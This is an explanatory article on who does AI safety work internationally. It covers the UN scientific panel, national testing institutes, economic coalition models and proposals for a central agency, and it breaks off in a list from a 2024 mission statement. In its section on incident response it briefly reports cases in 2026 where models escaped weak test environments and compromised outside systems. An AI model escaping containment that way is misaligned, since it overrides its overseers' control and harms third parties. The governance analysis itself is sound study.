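# Who does the work in international AI governance: formal mandates and ad hoc coalitions of states and developers

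## The bodies, the coalitions and the work

International AI governance is the set of institutions, agreements and working arrangements through which states, companies and researchers try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Part of it rests on formal legal instruments. One is resolution 79/325, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts who must report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The United Nations says the Panel does not set rules or enforce standards.

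Developers, also called labs, are the companies that train frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time. They test these models before release. A few national institutes also test the models, as do independent evaluators, which are non-governmental organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. By May 2026 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI did this work under directions from the US Secretary of Commerce and agreements with the companies, and no international instrument called for it.

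The body backed by the widest membership and the people who work directly on the models therefore seem, at first, to be separate. How much that matters depends on how much of the safety work each side does, what makes the small groups form, hold together or break up, and what ties them to bodies such as the UN.

A formal mandate consists of the tasks and powers that a founding text (a charter, treaty, resolution or law) gives to a body. An umbrella body is an institution with broad membership and a general mandate, such as the UN. An ad hoc coalition is a small group of states, developers or both that works together on a task without a treaty. Signing a common appeal is not enough to form one. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 17 states and 10 developers endorsed a call on AI at a summit hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron,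 in 2026, but they become a coalition only if they go on to do something together. Capacity is what a body can actually do, given its legal powers, money, skilled staff, computing power and access to models. A body may lack the capacity to carry out its mandate, or be capable of work that its mandate doesn't cover.

Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines multilateralism as three or more states coordinating their relations under general principles of conduct. It differs from "coalitions of the willing" in being more inclusive and routine. Natorski argues that states remain the decisive actors in AI diplomacy even where companies and campaigners take part, because states set the agenda, negotiate the text and carry it out. His argument concerns soft law, meaning declarations and principles without binding force. It may not apply to model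 testing, where a company owns the model being tested.

### Six tasks

"Safety work" covers at least six tasks, and they make very different demands on whoever takes them up.

Assessing the science means collecting research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, then judging how much of it is sound. The UN Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026, for example, covered seven domains, from the technical trajectory of AI to human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The Panel synthesises existing research, so its members depend on tests others have run.

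An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, CAISI and the company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on it, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI and Scale keep the questions private because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without having the skill it measures.

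Setting standards means agreeing on how to do something so that different people's results can be compared. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses instead of AI.

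Checking compliance means comparing a developer's conduct with what a rule or promise requires and, where the law allows, penalising breaches. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so the companies' conduct can be checked against it, but it provides no means of acting on a breach.

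Responding to incidents means finding out what went wrong, containing the damage and warning others who face the same risk. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to keep a registry of serious incidents and set containment standards, or rules for isolating a model under test from outside systems. CNA reported that the request followed a series of cases in which models had escaped weak test environments and compromised systems elsewhere.

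Convening governments means bringing states together and, if possible, getting them to agree on a text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, convened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The closing declaration was a political appeal with no firm funding, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* noted. Convening can still reach countries that the other tasks miss. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in a debate on the subject.

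### What a body needs

Whether a body can do any of this work depends on its legal authority, money and computing power, skilled staff, and access to models. The mix differs by task. A summit needs very little computing power but does need a host that most governments accept, while compliance checks depend heavily on legal authority.

Legal authority is the power to demand something, such as documents or a halt to a release, and to impose a consequence for refusal. It is easy to confuse with a list of duties. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen taskings, from national security evaluations to work on voluntary standards, but NIST says the leading companies work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis". An institute in that position can do a lot of testing without being able to require it.

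Money pays for staff and computing power. Evaluators need a lot of computing power because they may have to run a model many times, with different prompts and tools, before they see its best performance, a process called capability elicitation. Even well-equipped institutes ration computing power. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to first identify the decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find a signal. Poorer countries face a more basic shortage. Participants at Bridgetown proposed that countries in a region share pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI models run, and Guterres has proposed a capacity-building fund with initial pledges of about three billion dollars. Berliner Zeitung reported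 that the summit's declaration named no donors for the fund.

Skilled staff are scarce in much of the world. Guterres said in Barbados that many countries lack the expertise and resources to assess AI systems, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, Head Topics reported. A rich government can also reassign the people it has. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report by The Information.

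What a tester can learn about a model depends on their level of access. Anyone can put questions to a public model. Pre-release access lets an outside tester examine a model before the public can use it. Some developers also provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which NIST describes as frequent practice in CAISI's evaluations. If a public model refuses to discuss a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not what the model could have explained without it.

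Access to the models matters most for testing, because nothing else can replace it. A government can raise money, hire people and buy chips, but the most capable models belong to a few companies, most of them American, and are kept on those companies' computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Yet Stan (2026) reported in September, in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies". The administration reversed its position in October. When a reporter asked how durable the new arrangement was, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,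 answered that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about permanence.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test the model. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026. But testers who wait for such a release get the model no earlier than anyone else.

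### The actors

Resolution 79/325 created two UN mechanisms, the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is a forum for all member states, which companies, academics and civil society also attend, and the Panel presents its annual report there. The Dialogue held its first substantive session in Geneva in July 2026. Neither mechanism has regulatory power.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market economies, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019 that many governments have used as a template. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, began as a separate initiative in 2020 and has worked within the OECD since 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule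 of law and opened it for signature in 2024.

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI. The British government set up one of them, UK AISI, after the first AI safety summit in 2023. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Institutes from nine countries and the European Union meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and maintaining usable logs, according to UK AISI.

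CAISI is its American counterpart. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It evaluates models, drafts voluntary standards and is the companies' main contact in the US government for testing. NIST also lists among the centre's duties guarding American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, which makes one of the field's principal testers an advocate for the industry it tests.

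Two private organisations appear repeatedly in the record. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. METR is a non-profit research organisation in California and an independent evaluator. It specialises in AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The European Union fits neither side of the contrast. It is a supranational body founded on treaties, so it is no ad hoc coalition, and it is a limiting case because its mandate includes binding powers over developers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which binds companies in all 27 member states and foreign companies that sell there. The EU's members have given it lawmaking powers that the UN's members have kept for themselves,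 so the EU is a poor guide to what the UN could do with a better-drafted resolution.

People disagree about how far those powers reach. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Four days later, the 400 scientists asked for a new international body. They and Virkkunen were arguably answering different questions. European law applies to foreign developers mainly through the European market, so it is harder to apply to an accident in an American laboratory during a test of a model that nobody in Europe can buy yet.

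### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles who does the work. Theory can specify the conditions under which a small group is enough, but it cannot establish that AI meets them. Founding texts show what powers a body has and financial accounts show its resources, but it may not use those powers. Testing records are more direct evidence because they identify the tester and the model, but they are incomplete and overrepresent those who publish. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, for example, includes tests of unreleased models, which outsiders cannot examine.

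Scientific reports name their authors and often their staff, so readers can see who worked on them, but the reports' influence is harder to trace. Tony Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such assessments need scientists who are free of political influence and governments that find the results usable. A list of authors can help readers judge the scientists' independence, but it is little guide to what ministers did afterwards.

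Case histories give the order of events, including who left a coalition and when, which no founding text can supply. There are few of them, and they tend to cover coalitions that attracted attention, so a pattern among them may only reflect which cases were chosen. The incidents of 2026 strained working arrangements and showed who could get information from a developer and on what authority. But outsiders know only about the incidents that somebody disclosed.

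Older international regimes, such as the one for nuclear material, have decades of outcomes to study, which AI governance does not yet have, but the comparison is weaker where the older technology was easier to count or harder to copy. Institutional mapping, which charts the members, mandates or formal agreements that bodies share, can show where a coalition connects to an umbrella body, but not whether staff, data or money ever move between them.

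## Theory: when a small group is enough

A small group can do a job on behalf of the world when the work produces a public good. People benefit from a public good whether or not they helped produce it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A published warning about a dangerous model is an example. Whether a small group is enough depends on how its members' contributions combine and on how much other states gain by leaving the work to the group. Economists developed most of this theory for environmental treaties, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

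### Three ways contributions add up

Economists traditionally assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members supply. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Write q_i for what state i supplies and G for the amount of the good that everyone enjoys:

- Summation: G = Σ q_i. Every contribution counts equally, as with cuts in carbon emissions.
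- Best-shot: G = max q_i. Only the largest contribution counts.
- Weakest-link: G = min q_i. Only the smallest contribution counts.

Suppose three states contribute 1, 2 and 6 units. The world gets 9 units under summation, 6 under best-shot and 1 under weakest-link. An extra unit from the largest contributor would help under summation and best-shot. Under weakest-link, only an extra unit from the smallest contributor would help.

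In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied the distinction to international problems and described best-shot goods as ones that states can supply "unilaterally or minilaterally", alone or in a small group. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives the example of a system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could build to keep everyone safe. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because a single country where the virus still circulates can undo the work of the rest.

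Hirshleifer found that when contributions are voluntary, the shortfall is larger for best-shot goods than for summation goods, and smaller for weakest-link goods. If any one of several states could build the asteroid defence, each has a reason to wait for another to do it. Under weakest-link, a state that holds back lowers the amount it enjoys itself, so it gains little by shirking. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people who contributed in sequence. Free riding, which means enjoying a good without helping to supply it, was lowest under weakest-link and highest under best-shot.

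Optimism about weakest-link goods is justified only if every participant wants the good and can afford its share. A poor state may want to eradicate polio but lack the clinics to do it. Anomaly notes that richer states then have a selfish reason to help, since their own safety depends on eradication.

Pure best-shot and weakest-link goods are rare. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) deals with "better-shot" goods, where smaller contributions still add something to the largest one, and "weaker-link" goods, where contributions above the minimum still have some value. A suitable institution can increase cooperation on both.

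### The six tasks under these rules

Evaluation is close to a best-shot good. The published results of a competent test are as useful to a ministry in Nairobi as to the government that paid for the test, provided both are dealing with the same model. A second test adds less but may catch an error in the first, so "better-shot" is the more accurate label. Assessing the science works in much the same way, so a few well-equipped teams can do both tasks for everyone.

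Whether an evaluation is a public good depends on whether its results are published. If the tester shows them only to the developer and its own government, the evaluation is a club good, which members can share without using it up but outsiders can't have. The ministry in Nairobi learns nothing, however good the test was. A count of completed evaluations, such as CAISI's, therefore overstates the public good if many of the results stay private. Secrecy may still be justified, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous.

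Containment of dangerous models is close to a weakest-link good. If nine developers isolate their models properly and a tenth lets one escape, the public gets the tenth developer's level of protection. A coalition of careful developers can improve its own security and still leave everyone about as exposed as before, unless it can recruit or restrain the careless one. The weakest-link description exaggerates, because a careless developer with a weak model does little harm. Protection depends on the worst practice among developers whose models are dangerous, and that group may be small. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the number of companies that international governance needed to focus on at five to ten. Open-weight models make it harder to keep that number small.

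Compliance checks share this weakness, since problems can go unnoticed at any developer that nobody inspects. In incident response, one early warning can serve the whole world, but every operator must then secure its own systems.

Once most testers use a standard format for their results, the others want to use it too. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls this a coordination game, as distinct from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. A small group can therefore draft a good reporting format and expect others to adopt it without any threat. A standard that forces developers to delay a profitable release is more like a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would like its rivals to follow it without doing so itself. One willing host is enough to convene governments, but each government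 that stays away reduces what the meeting can settle.

### How large a group holds together

When several states must share the work, it is also hard to keep them in the agreement. No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer to remain. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) analysed such agreements with two models and found in both that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad (2003) sets out a very simple model of this kind.

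The model has n identical states, each of which can act or not. Acting costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. In the model, b is smaller than c, so no state would act alone, and c is smaller than nb, so all would be better off if all acted. States first choose whether to join a group. The members then decide together whether to act, while each outsider decides for itself.

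Outsiders never act, since each would pay c for a return of only b. In a group of k members, each gets kb − c if the group acts and nothing if it doesn't, so the group acts only when kb is at least c. The stable size is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. (Kolstad requires kb to exceed c, which changes the answer only when c/b is itself a whole number.)

With n = 10, b = 1 and c = 3.5, the group needs at least four members, because 3 is less than 3.5. Each of the four gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gets 4 without acting. If all ten acted, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

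Nobody leaves the group of four, even though outsiders do eight times better. If one member left, the remaining three would stop acting because they would no longer benefit from it, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. Nobody joins either, because a fifth member would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, less than the 4 it gets as an outsider. Larger groups lose members for the same reason. Each member of a group of five gets 1.5 but could get 4 by leaving, since the other four would continue to act.

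The outcome changes a good deal with the size of the benefit. Here are three cases with ten states and the cost fixed at 3.5:

| Benefit of each action (b) | Stable group | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Total if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 53 | 265 |

Nine states cooperate when there is little to gain, but only two do when the stakes are high, and the world then gets a fifth of the possible gain. Kolstad calls this a "well-known, though depressing, result". A small group can therefore be stable and worth having but still not be enough. The number of members is also a poor guide to what a coalition achieves, since the pair in the bottom row achieves far more than the nine in the top row.

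A study from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's examples in which states choose how much to do. Its ten identical countries each do a little even without a treaty, for a combined benefit of 38,000. Three will sign a treaty, which raises the total to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. The study adds that it isn't obvious how such a treaty would start, because every country would rather stay out while others sign.

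The small group sizes that economic models predict are open to dispute. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, noted that economists had derived these sizes from particular formulas for costs and benefits, and found that stable groups can be large under other cost functions. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, modeled coalitions over time whose members cooperate only partly, and found that these coalitions could be large and could grow.

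Which groups are stable also depends on how stability is defined. In the ten-state example, a state considering leaving assumes that the others will then do whatever suits them best. Kolstad describes an alternative in which the whole agreement lapses if anyone leaves. All ten states would then stay, since each would lose 6.5 by leaving. But the threat is hard to believe, because the remaining nine would get 5.5 each if they carried on and nothing if they stopped. Under a third definition, farsighted stability, a state considers who else might leave after it. A group of eight could then also be stable. Each member gets 4.5, but the first to leave would end up with 4 if others followed until only four members remained.

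### What payments, exclusion and penalties change

Members could pay others to join, but each paying member would then gain by leaving. In the example, the four could offer a fifth state 2.5, the difference between the 4 it gets outside and the 1.5 it would get inside. Each of the four would pay 0.625 and gain 1 from the newcomer's action, raising its payoff from 0.5 to 0.875. But if one of the four left, the other members would still find it worthwhile to act, and the leaver would get 4 and pay nothing.

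This is why Barrett concluded in a 2000 article that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries compensated poor ones for joining. In his account, the payments mostly shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

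Exclusion is more powerful. If outsiders got none of the benefit, the fifth state would get 1.5 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it would join, and so would all the others, until each of the ten had 6.5. With partial exclusion, a large group could last if something brought it into being, but a small group might never grow into it. Suppose outsiders get 70 per cent of the benefit. A member that left the full group of ten would get 6.3, less than the 6.5 it has, so the full group would hold. But a fifth state deciding whether to join four others would get 1.5 by joining and 2.8 by staying out, so it would stay out.

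If an AI coalition publishes its test results, everyone can use them, but outsiders have one less reason to help produce them. Restricting the results to members gives others a reason to join but makes the results less of a public good. A coalition could try to get both benefits, for instance by publishing its findings but sharing its test methods, or its early access to models, only with those who contribute.

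A penalty can serve the same purpose as exclusion. In the example, staying out saves a state c − b, or 2.5, whatever the size of the group, so any larger penalty would make joining the better choice. It is hard to make the threat believable, because the states that impose a penalty usually suffer from it too. The Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with trade sanctions, and Barrett argues that governments believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out, since production of the banned chemicals would otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. He also observes that a sanction that works never has to be used, so the lack of any recorded use doesn't show that it had no effect.

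### Why governments choose small and informal groups

Small groups can also sustain cooperation more easily because their members deal with each other often. Barrett traces the point to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and explains it partly by the fact that a few neighbours meet often enough to return favours and slights. In principle, this repeated contact could let patient states sustain any level of cooperation by threatening to withdraw their own if anyone cheats. But Barrett says that states renegotiate in practice. If the injured parties can gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again, the threat becomes less credible, and full cooperation among three or more states may be impossible.

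In 2009, the columnist Moisés Naím recommended "minilateralism", which he defined as bringing together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest effect on a problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* discusses a climate model in which splitting the UN's negotiations into smaller groups of states doesn't help, but negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters does. A small group is useful when it includes those who cause the problem or can solve it. Five governments with no frontier developers or testers among them would reach agreement easily but would have little to decide.

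Governments must also decide how formal to make the group. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) describes a spectrum of arrangements between states, with bodies such as the G7 and G20 towards the informal end. These bodies lack a treaty, a permanent secretariat or both. The number of informal intergovernmental organisations rose from 27 to 72 in three decades, according to E-International Relations, which draws on Vabulas and Snidal's count.

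Informal groups suit a field that moves as fast as AI because officials can start work without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, and can change their plans when a new kind of model appears. Governments also give up less authority. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker 2024) distinguishes pooling, in which states make decisions together, from delegation, in which they give an international body authority to act. Informal groups let states pool decisions without taking on legal obligations or delegating anything. But governments can also leave these groups without breaking a treaty. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) discusses how members of informal bodies sometimes delegate more to them as the years pass, so a group that has no secretariat today may still get one later.

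Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, disputes efficiency-based explanations of why states choose informal organisations, and emphasises what states want and how much power they have. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* also treats power as central, with established powers using informal bodies to preserve their privileges and rising powers using them to bargain for a redistribution. If this is right, the existence of a small AI coalition is weak evidence that the task needed only a few states, because the powerful may have kept it small to suit themselves.

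### Orchestration

An umbrella body that can neither test models nor compel developers can still pursue its goals by enlisting and supporting others who have the means it lacks. Political scientists call this orchestration, an idea Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl developed in *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). The orchestrating body finds an intermediary that already shares its aim, offers it an incentive such as money, recognition or a part in discussions, and relies on it to influence the people whose conduct matters. Because the intermediary can refuse, orchestration suits bodies with high standing and little power, and fails when no capable intermediary shares their goals.

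The UN Panel's use of existing test results isn't quite orchestration. The UN would come closer if it asked several institutes to test models in languages they now neglect and, in return, put their findings before all member states.

Influence can also run the other way. Hagebölling (2021) studied how states use informal groups like the G7 and G20 to steer other international institutions. In that arrangement, the small group sets the direction and a larger or more formal organisation does the work. So a link between a coalition and an umbrella body doesn't by itself show which is using the other.

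### Where the models fit AI badly

The least realistic assumption in the coalition model is that the ten states are identical, and dropping it improves the outlook. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that differences among countries make public goods easier to provide. Suppose one of the ten states gets a benefit of 5 from each action instead of 1. It would act alone for a net gain of 1.5, and the other nine would each get 1 without acting. Similarly, a government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its own territory may well test models whether or not others join it. But other states can't count on getting the tests they need, because a government testing for its own reasons will study the risks that worry it, in its own language, and may not share the results.

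The model fits companies less well than states. It assumes that whoever bears the burden of acting also decides whether to act. In pre-release testing, the tester pays for staff and computing power, but the developer decides whether the test happens and bears the risk of delay and embarrassment. The amount of testing is therefore limited by both the tester's capacity and what the developer permits. Even though the results are a best-shot good, producing them depends on both parties. However, a developer may benefit privately from outside testing, by finding faults early or reassuring customers, and in that case no coalition needs to persuade it.

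Access can also be withdrawn. In the textbook coalition, the remaining members lose the departing member's contribution and carry on if doing so is still worthwhile. But if that member controls the models, the others may have nothing left to test. The threat of total collapse, implausible among ten identical states, is believable here. It could hold a group together, but it also gives the indispensable member a great deal of leverage, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it wanted to review American companies' models before UK AISI tested them.

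A further difference is that nobody knows how large the benefits of AI safety work are. Kolstad studied how uncertainty affects coalition size, and the numbers in the table above can illustrate his results. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.4 or 3. If states knew which, they would form a group of nine in one case and two in the other, or 5.5 on average. If they never find out, they act on the average benefit of 1.7, and the stable group has only three members. If they find out after joining but before acting, the stable group has two. With other numbers, finding out can make the group larger.

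Some political scientists expect uncertainty to help states cooperate. Kolstad cites Oran Young's argument that states are more inclined to accept a fair rule when they can't tell whether they will win or lose from it. Young's argument is about uncertainty over who will benefit, while the argument that uncertainty hurts cooperation is about the size of the benefit. Governments face both kinds of uncertainty with AI. A good evaluation reduces uncertainty about the size of the benefit, but it may also lead some governments to leave a coalition by showing them that they have less at stake than they thought.

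### One central body or many

One answer to the gaps small groups leave is a central institution strong enough to change the incentives. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes. Its model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The institutes would first run evaluations, then develop common safeguards through the AI summits, then monitor whether countries applied them, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips.

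In the coalition model, this is exclusion, because members can withhold chips from outsiders, who would benefit from a safer world anyway. Belfield argues that withholding chips could work because so few firms make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. He says his argument assumes that progress will continue to need ever more computing power. Withholding chips would be much less effective if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less computing power, or across many small sites. He also wrote in September 2024 and built on American reporting rules that have since changed.

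There is also a political objection. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She warns that schemes relying on a club of technologically advanced states risk creating or deepening a divide between members and outsiders. Critics have long made the same complaint about the nuclear regime. A country that cannot buy chips until the club approves its laws may see the agency as a way of keeping it behind. Hatz also reports research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that states need considerable mutual trust to share complex safety technology, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A central body might help build that trust, but it would need some trust from the start.

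Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the wider debate in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argue that a single institution would avoid duplicated effort and have more political power than several separate forums, but stress the danger that it would be slow and brittle. A well-designed body could deter forum shopping, in which a state takes its case to whichever institution is likely to favour it, but locking in a bad design could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

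The three aggregation rules suggest that whether a small group is enough depends on the task. Centralising evaluation offers little, because a few competing teams can already serve everyone if they publish, and a single official tester might miss what a rival would catch. The case for centralising containment is much stronger, because a voluntary coalition has no power over a careless developer outside it. But even a central body with universal membership may not end free riding. Barrett points out that free riding persists when states negotiate by consensus, because they can all sign a treaty that requires too little of anyone. He criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on emission limits before working out how to secure participation and enforce the agreement. The founders of an AI agency would likewise do well to settle what they could withhold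 from a state that refused to join before negotiating what members must do.

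## Founding texts and accounts: powers, money and staff

Of the international bodies described so far, only the European Union can make a developer open a model for testing or take it off the market. The UN's 193 member states gave their Panel and Dialogue no such power and no new money. UK AISI and CAISI have budgets and technical staff, but they get access to an unreleased model only if the company that owns it agrees.

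### What resolution 79/325 lets the UN do

The quickest way to find a body's powers is to look at the verbs in its founding text and whom they affect. For example, a body that may inspect laboratories can act on a developer, while one that may only discuss inspections can't.

The Panel's founding text is UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under it, the Panel issues assessments, elects its chairs, sets up working groups, consults outside experts informally, updates the General Assembly up to twice a year and presents its report to the Dialogue. It has no right to obtain companies' documents or to receive replies to its letters.

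The Panel works only from existing research. If a developer withholds the result of a dangerous test, the Panel may ask one of the company's scientists about it, but the scientist may decline to answer.

The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could presumably write that testing before release catches certain faults, and how often, but telling governments to make such testing compulsory would be prescriptive. The Assembly didn't define the boundary between the two, and much useful advice lies close to it. If the Panel reported that one safeguard fails far more often than another, many readers would take that as a recommendation, however neutral the wording.

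The resolution uses the word "requires" three times, each time for people who want a seat on the Panel. They must disclose conflicts of interest, keep the disclosure up to date and commit to taking a substantial part in the work. The wording is weaker for everyone else. The Assembly requests help from the Secretary-General and encourages states, companies and foundations to give money. The resolution names the private sector only once, as a possible donor. The Panel must make such gifts public, which helps outsiders notice a conflict of interest but doesn't prevent one.

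The Dialogue's mandate is worded even more weakly, as a platform to "discuss", "share" and "facilitate", and it meets for no more than two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary, which the governments present don't have to endorse. The Dialogue comes closest to making a decision in 2027, when the co-chairs of its second meeting must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for both the Panel and the Dialogue.

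Stronger verbs in resolution 79/325 would have changed little by themselves. The General Assembly can decide the UN's own budget and internal arrangements, but its resolutions on most other subjects don't bind states, let alone companies. Governments would have to conclude a treaty or pass national laws to give the Panel a right to see private test results. They were probably able to adopt the resolution by consensus because it required them to do neither.

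The Assembly was just as sparing with staff, asking the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", which means borrowing people the UN already employs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The secretariat handles logistics and gives the Panel other support on request, but it doesn't direct the scientific work. The UN doesn't review or approve the Panel's findings.

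In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, the former negotiator Tony Oweke gives a political reason for sharing the secretariat among several offices. UN bodies with overlapping digital mandates compete for shrinking donor money, and sometimes lobby governments to enlarge one mandate at another's expense, so member states didn't want to give the secretariat to a single office. Sharing it makes it less likely that one agency will capture it, but the borrowed officials have other duties and other superiors.

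Oweke also criticises the resolution for leaving out rules of procedure, on which governments couldn't agree. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of all member states sets rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The AI Panel's chairs had to work out their own. The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, so they had four months to design and use a procedure. The lack of agreed rules also means that no government can use them to delay a finding it dislikes, as governments can in the older panels.

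The mandate may also be short. The Assembly can decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue during the review of the Compact, at a session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly appointed the Panel's first members in February 2026 for three years, so they may still be serving when governments decide whether the Panel continues.

### Intentions, recommendations and an unfinished treaty

The Network began with a text of about a page and a half. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission issued the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its main verbs are "intend", "plan" and "hope". The members planned to work together in four areas, and they attached one escape clause to each:

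- Research: they would share the most relevant results "as appropriate".
- Testing: they might run joint tests and share results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate".
- Guidance: they would develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests, "where appropriate".
- Inclusion: they would share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, "where appropriate".

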